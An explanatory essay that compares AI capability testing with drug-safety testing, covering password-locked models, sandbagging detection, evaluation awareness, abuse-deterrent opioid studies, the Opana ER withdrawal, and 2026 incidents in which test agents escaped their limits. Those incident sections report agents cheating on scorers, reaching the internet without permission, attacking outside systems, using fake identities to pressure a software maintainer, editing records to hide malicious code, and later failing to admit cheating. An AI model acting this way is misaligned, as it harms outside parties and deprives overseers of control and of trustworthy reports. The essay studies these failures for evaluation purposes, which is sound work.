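The estimate of s applies to a new model only if its hidden capabilities are about as hard to recover as planted ones. There are reasons to expect planted ones to be easier. Researchers usually train the model to do the task well and then hide the ability, so it may be unusually easy to recover. Hiding it with a little fine-tuning may also change the model only superficially, so that a little more fine-tuning can undo the change.

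Greenblatt and colleagues checked the second possibility with small models that learned a toy task, applying simple functions to strings of numbers. Models trained with the password lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through later fine-tuning. But the number of examples was still small, and all of the models eventually unlocked, so this difference did not overturn the result.

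A planted capability can also be harder to find than a natural one. Nobody has deliberately hidden an ordinary model's abilities, and it may fail only because the testers worded a question badly. But the red team in the auditing game was trying to defeat the testers. Its models are a reasonable stand-in for a dishonest developer's models, but they may be an unnecessarily hard test for people who will examine an honest developer's models.

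In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that a test model needs to resist elicitation to be useful. If a few simple prompts recover what it knows, they may have worked because the model hid its knowledge poorly, not because the prompts were good. They also warn that training can destroy the ability instead of hiding it, in which case even a perfect method would fail. Researchers therefore need evidence that the ability is still present. With a password-locked model, they can check by entering the password. Finke and colleagues, whose models look for security flaws in software, check whether the correct answer appears in the model's private reasoning even when it is missing from the final reply.

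Password-locked models also leave out much of what makes elicitation difficult. As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, tests on these models measure whether a method can recover abilities that the right prompt would bring out. They do not measure how much a model would gain from better tools or a better scaffold. A team could recover every password-locked ability and still miss the network attack that needs at least 500,000 tokens if the team never gave any model that many.

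A more natural positive control for that kind of failure would be a model whose ability other testers have already found. For example, the AI Security Institute knows of cyber tasks that models solve with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Someone could give one of those models to a new team without revealing the earlier result and check whether the team raises the token budget enough. Such cases would be more realistic than planted ones but harder to collect. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues turned to password-locked models partly because few natural examples were known.

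### Did the training reveal the ability or create it?

Fine-tuning is usually the best way to recover a planted capability, but it can create one that the model did not have before. A model that passes a hacking test after training on hundreds of solved exercises may have learned to hack from those exercises.

Researchers know that a planted capability was there before training began, because the password unlocked it. For an ordinary model, they have to infer whether training revealed a capability or taught it. One solved problem is too little to teach programming, so if training on a single example turns a poor programmer into a good one, the model almost certainly had the skill already. A model that improves sharply after four examples and hardly at all after another 500 probably had the skill too, while steady improvement over thousands of examples looks more like learning.

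Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on answers from the same weak models that the locked models had learned to imitate, and performance still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Such poor answers seem unlikely to have taught the models much.

Testers can also score the model on tasks that were not in the training set. A model that has memorised the route to one server will fail on a different network. The new tasks have to differ enough that copying the examples would not help. Even then, success does not prove that the model had the ability before training, because a model can learn a general skill from a few hundred examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on one branch of mathematics, their performance recovered in the others. That looks like strong evidence of a hidden ability, but it would be weaker if the training had been long enough to teach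 mathematics.

Testers can also give the same training to a model that is not hiding anything. In the auditing game, some decoys' scores rose after fine-tuning, which is one reason the blue team struggled to tell them from the locked models. The decoys may have learned something, or the example may have shown them how to format an answer. Only improvement beyond the decoys' gains would be evidence of deliberate underperformance.

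### Models that may notice the test

Unlike a drug molecule, an AI model may respond to being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with this ability could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on the test.

According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and acknowledges that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. The company also says that a model could temporarily lower its performance on a test of dangerous capabilities, on human instructions or by its own choice. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but also plans to use evidence such as monitoring after release so that it does not rely on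 realism alone.

These are warnings about what could happen, not a finding that sandbagging has distorted a particular result. Anthropic (2025) had already raised a more ordinary doubt about its methods when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4 was capable of deception and sabotage. It said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of those capabilities.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment, which checked for harmful aims and behaviour. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. The assessment concerned the model's propensities rather than its capabilities, but missing known misbehaviour is like failing a positive control, because the misbehaviour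 was real and the test should have found it.

Planted capabilities are only a partial check on whether testers would catch sandbagging. Moxifloxacin is a fair check on a QT study because the equipment measures its effect and the test drug's effect in the same way, and neither drug can react to being measured. A password-locked model underperforms in a fixed way that it learned in training. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. But such a model might also be harder to catch if it adapts to the testers' methods.

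For now, the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* recommends that developers fine-tune models on correct answers to the test itself, to remove any sandbagging. The paper notes that this can be difficult in practice, because many open-ended tasks have no perfect answer to train on and outside testers often lack the access they would need to train the model.

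## Which drug harms must be provoked, and which AI dangers appear unprompted?

The liver trial counts injuries among patients who take a drug as directed. Some drugs also injure people who misuse them, and a company that wants to know about this danger in advance has to try misusing the drug in its own laboratory. The company then has the same problem as the testers with the simulated network, because someone more determined may succeed where its staff failed.

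### Trying to defeat a tablet

Many opioid painkillers come as tablets that release their dose slowly. Some people alter the tablets to get the whole effect at once, or to snort or inject the drug. Manufacturers have responded with "abuse-deterrent" products, such as tablets that are hard to crush or dissolve. The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), a guidance document for companies, describes four categories of study:

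- **Category 1, laboratory:** staff try to defeat the formulation and record how much effort it takes.
- **Category 2, blood levels:** researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream, and how fast, from altered and intact tablets.
- **Category 3, appeal:** volunteers rate how much they like the effect of the altered product. A positive control, an opioid with a history of abuse, shows that the ratings can detect a drug people like.
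- **Category 4, after release:** researchers check whether people actually abuse the product less.

The laboratory work comes first because it shows which way of altering the tablet releases the most opioid, and the studies in people can then use that method. The FDA's *General Principles for Evaluating the Abuse Deterrence of Generic Solid Oral Opioid* (2017) likewise says that a company should find the most effective way to alter both the generic and the original product before comparing them. In the terms used earlier for AI tests, the most effective method is e*. A company that tried only a weaker method would not learn how well its tablet resists people who use a better one.

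The 2015 guidance also says that some of the studies of appeal may be unnecessary if laboratory staff cannot defeat the slow release and altered tablets produce the same blood levels as intact ones. Whether a company can skip those studies therefore depends heavily on how hard the staff tried.

The FDA asks for tests that establish "the degree of effort required" to defeat the product. Staff should try both simple and sophisticated methods, and it may help to ask people who abuse opioids what they would do. Once a method works, staff need not try more sophisticated ones.

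For generic drugs, the FDA grades this effort in tiers. Each tier groups methods of similar complexity, difficulty and effort, and each is harder than the last. At each relevant tier, a company must show that its copy is "no less abuse deterrent" than the original, whether people swallow, snort, smoke or inject it. If the methods in a tier defeat the original's deterrence, the FDA treats the original as having none at that tier and doesn't ask for a comparison. The guidance suggests methods for each tier and lets companies add others, but a tablet that resists them all could still fail against an untested method.

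The FDA uses "abuse-deterrent" to mean that a product meaningfully deters abuse, not that it prevents it. Companies can generally show this only by comparing the product with another one. None of the technologies available in 2015 had proved successful against the most common form of abuse, which is swallowing several intact tablets. Some abuse may always be possible, because the product has to deliver the opioid to patients. If users get round the formulation so that it no longer deters them, the FDA may require the company to change the label.

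AI testers could make comparative claims too. CSIS recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular person or group to a harmful outcome than their existing tools do. Such a claim is easier to support than the claim that nobody can misuse the model, but testers still have to try hard enough to find out what the model adds.

### What happened to Opana ER

Opana ER was a slow-release tablet containing the opioid oxymorphone. The FDA approved it in 2006 for people to swallow, but some users snorted or injected it. In February 2012, its manufacturer, Endo, released a version meant to resist crushing and dissolving. The FDA allowed Endo to sell it, but the company's evidence did not convince the agency that it would meaningfully reduce abuse, and the FDA refused to let the label describe it as abuse-deterrent.

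That August, a kidney specialist told the Tennessee health department about three patients with unexplained thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (TTP), a disorder in which clots form in small blood vessels. It is often fatal without treatment. About 1 person in 100,000 develops TTP each year, yet all three patients lived in the same rural county and injected drugs. The department asked specialists across the state to look for similar cases, and by the end of October it knew of 15, none of them fatal (Marder, Kirschke and colleagues, 2013, *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse*).

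The investigators compared these patients with 28 people at a methadone clinic who had also injected drugs recently but did not have the illness. Fourteen of the 15 patients had injected the new Opana ER, compared with eight of the 28 others. The odds of having injected it were 14 to 1 among the patients and 8 to 20 among the others, an odds ratio of 35.0. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.9 to 312.1, because the study was so small and only one patient had not reported injecting the tablets, but even the lower end indicates a strong association.

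The cause was less clear. The new tablets contained inactive ingredients that the old ones lacked. One of these, polyethylene oxide, had lowered platelet counts in rats injected with it in an earlier experiment. But reformulated OxyContin, another opioid, also contained it, and nobody had reported the illness in people who injected that drug. Marder and colleagues could not say which ingredient was responsible, or whether how users prepared the new tablets made a difference. If the added ingredients did cause the illness, a change meant to discourage injection made it more dangerous.

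No study in people had examined the risk of injecting the new tablets. The laboratory tests measured how hard it was to extract the opioid, not the effects of injecting the tablet's other ingredients, so they could not have given a negative result for TTP.

A different harm followed in Indiana in 2015, when HIV spread among people who injected oxymorphone in rural Scott County, infecting more than 180. None of the 15 Tennessee patients had HIV, although 12 had signs of hepatitis C, which also spreads through shared needles. The absence of HIV in Tennessee did not rule out an outbreak in Indiana, because the risk depended on whether someone in the group carried the virus.

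In June 2017, the FDA asked Endo to take Opana ER off the market, and the company agreed the next month. The FDA was concerned that abuse had shifted from snorting to injection after the reformulation. It had warned of this kind of problem in its 2015 guidance. A product that is hard to snort but still possible to inject may push people towards injecting.

Determined users therefore disproved the expectation that the new tablets would be hard to inject. The FDA had never fully accepted that expectation, so it was not misled by a clean test. But the case does show that users have a large advantage over a laboratory with limited staff and a deadline, because they have years and can learn from one another.

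The illness was still a side effect in the ordinary sense. Users had to make a deliberate effort to get the drug into their veins, but nobody was trying to cause blood clots, and the clots then formed without further effort.

### What AI agents did without being asked

Several AI incidents in 2026 had a similar structure and involved *agents*, AI models that use tools to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one.

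In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products, and the company intended to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI calls the incident evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

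METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their answers. OpenAI says its scoring program did not run the check they were trying to get past, so the extra work did not improve their scores.

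Later that month, AISI found agents misbehaving in one of its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of an exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

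In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

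### How unprompted were these actions?

In both cases, people had asked the agents to attack something, but not outsiders. The testers had removed safeguards to bring out the models' hacking ability. The attacks on outsiders were an unintended result, much as blood clots were for people who used Opana for its opioid.

The tasks probably contributed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI says that agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some tried increasingly risky strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning.

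AISI found a similar problem in its own exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not finish without going beyond the intended limits. But some agents went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed to finish properly, so faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

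Unprompted behaviour can therefore depend on effort too. Testers who look for it only on easy tasks with small token budgets may miss behaviour that appears when a customer gives the same model a nearly impossible task and leaves it running for days. To see this behaviour, testers have to give the model the kinds of work that customers will give it, for as long as customers will, but they don't have to discover a clever method.

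Some unrequested attacks are closer to accidents. OpenAI describes a test by the security company Irregular in which a target's made-up name happened to match a real internet address. The testers had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it broke into the real website. The model did roughly what the testers had asked but attacked the wrong target, apparently because it mistook the site for part of the exercise.

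Another incident is harder to explain as a mistake. During a test, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, although Anthropic says there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make that evidence more obvious and let the model continue. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

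If agents attacked real systems only because they thought the systems were simulated, the same models might behave well in ordinary use. Anthropic's experiment counts against that explanation, but it concerns a single incident. AISI says that the evidence about what the agent understood in its own case is mixed, and that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

### Counting unprompted behaviour

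AISI's result can still be treated much like a side effect in a trial. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%, 95% confidence interval about 4% to 15%). The report also gives the number of runs for the two models responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol took its two actions in a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
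|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall 8% averages very different models, and a different mix would have changed it. The row for the other five models is weak evidence about any one of them. If they shared the 44 runs about equally, each had only about nine, and a model that misbehaves a quarter of the time would still have a 7 or 8% chance of not misbehaving in any of its runs.

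Runs are the right unit to count, not actions, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Counting each action separately would be like counting each symptom of one poisoned patient as a new patient.

Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's run involved an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Without that earlier agent, Sol might have had one fewer action, or none. Misbehaviour that spreads from run to run is more like an infection than a side effect, and the intervals in the table are too narrow because they assume independence.

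If all 122 runs had been clean, the rule of three would have put the upper limit at 3/122, or about 2.5%. That limit would apply to that mix of models, on those two networks, with open internet access, no filters and the same instructions. It would be weak evidence about an agent managing a company's email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its tests of the model's behaviour "does not establish reliability across settings".

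The definition of misbehaviour changes the count too. In AISI's separate study of cheating, an action counts if it is out of scope or explicitly forbidden and the model takes it to achieve the task's goal, whether or not it affects anyone outside the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that, by that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Every model in the study attempted to cheat in at least some runs. These rates can't be compared directly with the 3% and 21% in the table, because the tasks, the definition and one of the models were different.

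For unprompted behaviour, testers mainly need to know how often it occurs across the situations the model will meet in use. They can estimate that rate from a large sample of those situations, so more runs help in a way that repeating a poor elicitation method does not. Choosing a representative sample is difficult, as it is when a drug company recruits patients.

Testers may also create the situation deliberately. AISI has since built simulations that give a model the opportunity to attack the software supply chain without permission, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. This works somewhat as a treadmill test does for a heart patient, where a doctor provokes symptoms under supervision because it would be worse to wait for them to appear in the street. Nobody tells the model to misbehave, but the test will miss problems that appear only under other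 conditions.

### Harms that occurred before anyone noticed

The Hugging Face incident also involved a failure to detect and recognize what the agents were doing. An agent first messaged others on 12 May. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who responded to a related security incident in July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. Agents soon created another board. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

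The harm had already occurred and left evidence, as with an unrecorded liver injury. OpenAI rechecked its records with improved monitoring and found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. AISI says it is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. An audit like this can find only attacks that a model attempted.

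Asking a model what it did is less reliable than reading its records. Axios reports that in AISI's study of cheating, models often failed to admit afterwards that they had cheated, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Similarly, drug researchers use blood tests partly because patients forget symptoms or prefer not to mention them.

### Can surveillance after release fill the gap?

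Drug regulators don't expect trials to find every harm, so they rely on reports and studies after release, when far more people take the drug. Opioid abuse is hard to track this way because the people who know most about it are breaking the law.

Severtson, Kreider and colleagues (2020), in *Postmarketing Analysis of Misuse, Abuse, and Diversion of Xtampza ER*, studied one abuse-deterrent form of oxycodone by combining several imperfect sources: calls to poison centres, questionnaires from people entering addiction treatment, police reports, street prices and web posts. Their approach depends on users choosing to reveal what they have done, for example by calling a poison centre or seeking treatment.

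Between mid-2016 and mid-2019, pharmacies filled about 604,000 prescriptions for Xtampza ER. Poison centres covering over 93% of the US population recorded 10 cases of abuse or misuse. Among 22,793 people entering treatment, 21 said they had used it to get high in the past month. Police and other agencies reported five cases of people diverting it from legal sources.

These numbers mean little without a comparison to other opioids. Per prescription, ordinary fast-acting oxycodone had 2.3 times as many poison-centre cases as Xtampza ER, slow-release opioids without abuse-deterrent labels had 2.5 times as many, and other slow-release opioids with such labels had 5.2 times as many. A product can therefore pass the tests before release and still turn up more often in reports of abuse than products without the label. Most prescriptions for the other labelled opioids were for OxyContin, which may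 have been more sought after, so the comparison doesn't show that its formulation failed.

The sources did not all agree. Among people entering treatment, the difference between Xtampza ER and fast-acting oxycodone could have been due to chance. In more than 10% of the poison-centre and treatment cases, nobody had recorded the exact product, so the researchers had to estimate it. Severtson and colleagues note that, as of 2020, seven opioids on the market had labels describing abuse-deterrent properties based on tests done before release, but no opioid had a label saying that abuse had fallen in practice.

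OpenAI distinguishes two ways its Astra model could contribute to severe cyber attacks: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised action itself. Surveillance is much better suited to unauthorised action by an AI model than to misuse by people.

A customer whose agent deletes files or attacks another company usually has no reason to hide it, and the victim has good reason to complain. In AISI's exercise, a human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. Developers who run models on their own computers can also keep records and search them. If a developer scans a million customer runs with a monitor that catches half of all unsanctioned actions and finds none, the formula for under-recorded drug harms, 3/(nd), gives an upper limit of six in a million runs. Few tests before release could establish a limit nearly that low.

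The figure of one half is the weak point in this calculation, because developers may not know how much their monitors miss. OpenAI improved its monitor after its investigation, when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. An agent may also conceal what it has done, as the one in AISI's exercise did by editing its earlier activity.

A count of incidents also leaves out most of what investigators need. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards, and how the agent's reasoning developed. They should also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances, and whether a particular part of its training encouraged the behaviour. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying advanced models require incident reports and audit logs. Drug regulators similarly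 need to know the dose and the patient's other medicines to judge whether a drug caused an injury.

Misuse is much harder to monitor. Someone who gets a model to help with a crime wants to hide both the crime and the method. Opioid users hide their behaviour too, but the drug often injures them and they may go to hospital, which is how the Tennessee cluster came to light. Misuse of an AI model usually injures someone else, who may never learn that a model was involved.

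So d, the share of harms that reach the records, may be very low for misuse. It is probably lowest for the most skilled misusers, because the people best at eliciting a dangerous capability may also be among the best at concealing what they did, while clumsy misusers will leave traces. A year without a known case would then be evidence mostly about clumsy misusers.

Developers can still look for suspicious requests in their own records, which may reveal an attempt before it succeeds. But if they release a model's weights for anyone to download, people can run the model on their own machines, where the developers have no record of the requests. The developers also can't withdraw the model the way Opana ER was withdrawn from sale, because nobody can recall every downloaded copy.

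## How much elicitation effort is enough?

Suppose that the testers in the network exercise have spent three weeks and $50,000, and the model still has not reached the server. They could write another scaffold, double the token budget again or hire a better hacker. A drug company can calculate before a trial how many patients it needs to exclude a given risk, but the testers have no such formula for effort. Researchers and developers have suggested four rules for when testers can stop:

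- They have matched the skill, money and time of the people who might misuse the model.
- More effort no longer raises the score.
- The same methods recover capabilities that someone has planted in other models.
- The score is far enough below the danger threshold to allow for whatever they missed.

### Matching the misuser

The first rule is to match the effort to the decision that the test informs. If a developer is worried about lone amateurs, its testers need not try everything that a state intelligence agency would. But a red team's results can set an upper limit on the risk only if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. In Redwood Research's example, 100 contractors represent lone terrorists.

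A testing team can be stronger than a misuser in one respect and weaker in another. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes misusers by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For example, a team with a million dollars but no biologist is a poor substitute for a trained virologist who has only a laptop. Zhang wants developers to write down the misuser's profile before testing, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. That would make it harder for a developer to choose a conveniently weak misuser after seeing the results.

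The testers also have to spend the money as effectively as a misuser would. Wei and colleagues assumed that an attacker could split a fixed computing budget between improving the agent beforehand and running it on the target, and they looked for the best split at each budget. Testers who spend all $50,000 repeating one attempt have not matched someone who spends part of it on better instructions.

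The main weakness of this rule is that it requires guessing who the misusers are and what resources they have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for justifying its elicitation effort. The developer had linked that effort to misusers' resources and listed its techniques, but gave little detail about those resources.

Testers may also be unable to match the effort of the strongest misusers. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Outside testers may struggle to match even a modest misuser. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes get days instead of weeks to test a model, and often share a single connection to it with limited usage.

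When a model acts on its own, evaluators have no human misuser whose elicitation effort they could match. Skilled people also may not know the model's best strategy. Redwood Research notes that on one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might do worse.

### Stopping when the score stops rising

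Evaluators can apply the second rule without guessing about misusers. If using ten times as many tokens doesn't change the score, any misuser would gain little by buying more, including a rich one or one nobody anticipated.

But a score can level off because the method is poor. METR (2024) tested agents built on several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, and their scores had levelled off by the limit of 500,000 tokens per task. With a simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded about 5% of the time. The version that OpenAI trained further and released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time with a similarly simple scaffold. Testers with only the raw model would have seen its score level off and badly underestimated what a little more training could do.

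Some curves do not flatten within any budget available to testers. In a later review of ways to measure agents, METR points out that the score at a plateau is not well defined if the curve never plateaus.

### Planted capabilities and safety margins

Unlike both of these rules, recovering planted capabilities gives testers an estimate of s, the detection probability. But the planted capabilities may be unlike the one testers fear. Testers still have to decide what recovery rate is high enough, and the more capable the model seems before the test, the higher that rate has to be.

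Under the fourth rule, testers assume they will miss something and leave a margin for it. The margin can cover improvements that nobody has made yet, but someone has to choose its size. METR ran its GPT-4 experiment partly to find out how large the margin might need to be. OpenAI's further training had added 26 percentage points. METR's own work on tools, prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions added 8 more, from 30% to 38%.

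Suppose a model scores 40% and the danger threshold is 60%. With a margin of 8 points the model passes at 48%, but with a margin of 26 it fails at 66%. METR tentatively thought that large gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, which favours the smaller margin. But it still expected substantial room for improvement. METR did not have full access to the model's weights, and its tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI might have left more easy gains available. The 8-point gain could also have been due to chance. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could have been anything from about zero to 16 points.

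Those figures come from old models, and larger token budgets have since produced much bigger gains on some tasks. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can settle the matter by measurement. They argue that protection has to go beyond the capabilities testers have demonstrated, but that nobody can be certain how far.

### METR's guidelines

In its guidelines for eliciting capabilities, METR (2024) wants a score that reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring testers to make all of that improvement themselves. Testers do the basic work, then judge which remaining failures someone else could easily fix.

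The evaluators start with two separate sets of tasks, one for development and one for the final test. They train the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available. The scaffold needs to include a command line, room for the model to reason step by step, and a way to manage tasks too long for its memory. If the evaluators have several versions of the agent, they use the strongest.

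The testers then run the development tasks, find out why the agent fails, and sort the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What testers do if it appears in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and run the task again, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
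| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or leave it if they have already tried a reasonable fix in development |

During development, testers try to fix real failures too. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.

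The final score can be higher than any the model actually achieved, because a refusal may count as a success. As METR acknowledges, this will overestimate the model if testers wrongly treat a real failure as spurious, but in a safety test overestimating a model is less dangerous than underestimating it.

Testers separate development tasks from test tasks because a scaffold that suits the development tasks very well may do badly on others. If the development score is much higher than the test score, METR suggests also trying an agent fitted less closely to the development tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, suggests looking closely at two to five items first, then using roughly 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result.

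Using some tasks to tune the elicitation method improves it but leaves fewer tasks for the final test. With 100 similar tasks, testers might tune on 75 and keep 25 for the final test. If the model fails all 25, the 95% upper limit on the share of such tasks it can do is about 11%, compared with 3% if it had failed all 100. According to the guide, the number of tuning tasks usually matters more than the percentage, so testers with a large collection can keep a larger share for the final test.

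Using separate sets also means assuming that failures in the final test resemble those in development. Redwood Research imagines a developer with only ten dangerous tasks, five in each set. A model might deliberately underperform on just one, such as a task about secretly cooperating with other models. If that task is in the final set, training during development would not have removed the behaviour.

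METR also lists warning signs. Failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If a score drops after testers exclude or rerun certain attempts, someone may be manipulating the result. METR recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4 at the time, and checking that it scores about as expected. Testing with password-locked models is an optional further check.

At the end, the testers explain every failure. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their score.

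The first declaration is weaker than it may look, because METR does not ask testers to rule out the possibility that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week. If each strategy had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 63%.

METR released its guidelines in a collection labelled version 0.1. It described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. In July 2026, the international network still referred people who test agents to METR's example protocol.

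### The AI Security Institute's checklist and minimum budgets

The AI Security Institute has its own checklist for elicitation experiments, part of which is ordinary scientific practice. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a small pilot study, and keep test answers out of the material they use to improve the model. They report their results in a common format and include the methods that failed, which saves colleagues from repeating the work and helps others judge how hard the team tried.

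The rest of the checklist concerns skill. Researchers look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. It is hard to know when they have tried them all, because somebody can always write another prompt. The institute treats the more creative parts of the checklist as norms that will change with experience.

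AISI is working on a more definite stopping point for token budgets, which it calls a "minimum informative budget". Researchers raise the budget and check whether the model's *reach*, the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising. A failure below the minimum budget may only mean that the run was too short. AISI also wants to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs, which would save testers money.

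The minimum budget can be hard to find when the test set has gaps in task length. Suppose a set contains tasks that take a skilled person one, two, four and 20 hours. The model solves the four-hour task with 20 million tokens but nothing harder with 40 million or 80 million, so it seems to have stopped improving. But if the tokens a model needs increase in proportion to the length of the task, the 20-hour task needs about 100 million. The results would then be flat because the set has no tasks between four and 20 hours. Testers would need some tasks of six or eight hours to tell whether the model had reached its limit.

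### Does anyone need to know the ceiling?

In a 2026 talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that a single benchmark score obscures trends in capability and safety, because performance increasingly depends on how much computing the model uses. He proposed plotting performance against the amount of computing used. If the curve keeps rising, however, testers may run out of money before they find where it levels off.

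AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch and made progress that earlier models could not. At the price of AISI's most expensive cyber runs, a billion tokens would cost up to about $1,200. Ten attempts at each of 100 such tasks could therefore cost $1.2 million, and the testers would still not know what the model could do with ten billion tokens per attempt.

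One reply is that a developer can decide whether to release a model without knowing its ceiling, as long as the developer knows how well the model does at the largest budget a plausible misuser could afford. Brown's proposals are compatible with this, since he wants developers' safety frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use", which need not mean unlimited use. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that whoever makes the decision must state the assumed adversary, the test budget, the uncertainty they will accept, and the attack routes the test left out. A positive result needs less explanation, because a single confirmed case of serious help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict a model, even if nobody knows how often it would happen.

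The reply works best for one misuser with a known budget at the time of the test, but after release, many people try. Suppose each of 1,000 misusers has a 0.3% chance of finding a working method that the testers missed. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 95%, which is the rule of three in reverse. Real misusers copy one another, so they have fewer than 1,000 separate ideas, but copying also soon spreads one person's discovery to the others.

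Hobbyists can also put in more total time than contractors. A team of 100 contractors working full-time for four weeks would put in 16,000 hours, while 2,000 hobbyists each experimenting with a model for two hours a week would put in 208,000 hours in a year. Most of the hobbyists may only want a better programming assistant, but someone who wants to misuse the model can download the scaffolds they publish.

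Redwood Research proposes repeating the test. The red team can keep up with misusers because it can read the same publications. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can notice a dangerous improvement and respond. If the weights are open, the developer can still notice, but people already have the model and can retrain it however they like. In that case, the red team has to anticipate in the first test the methods that people will develop over several years.

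### OpenAI's imitation of a strong attacker

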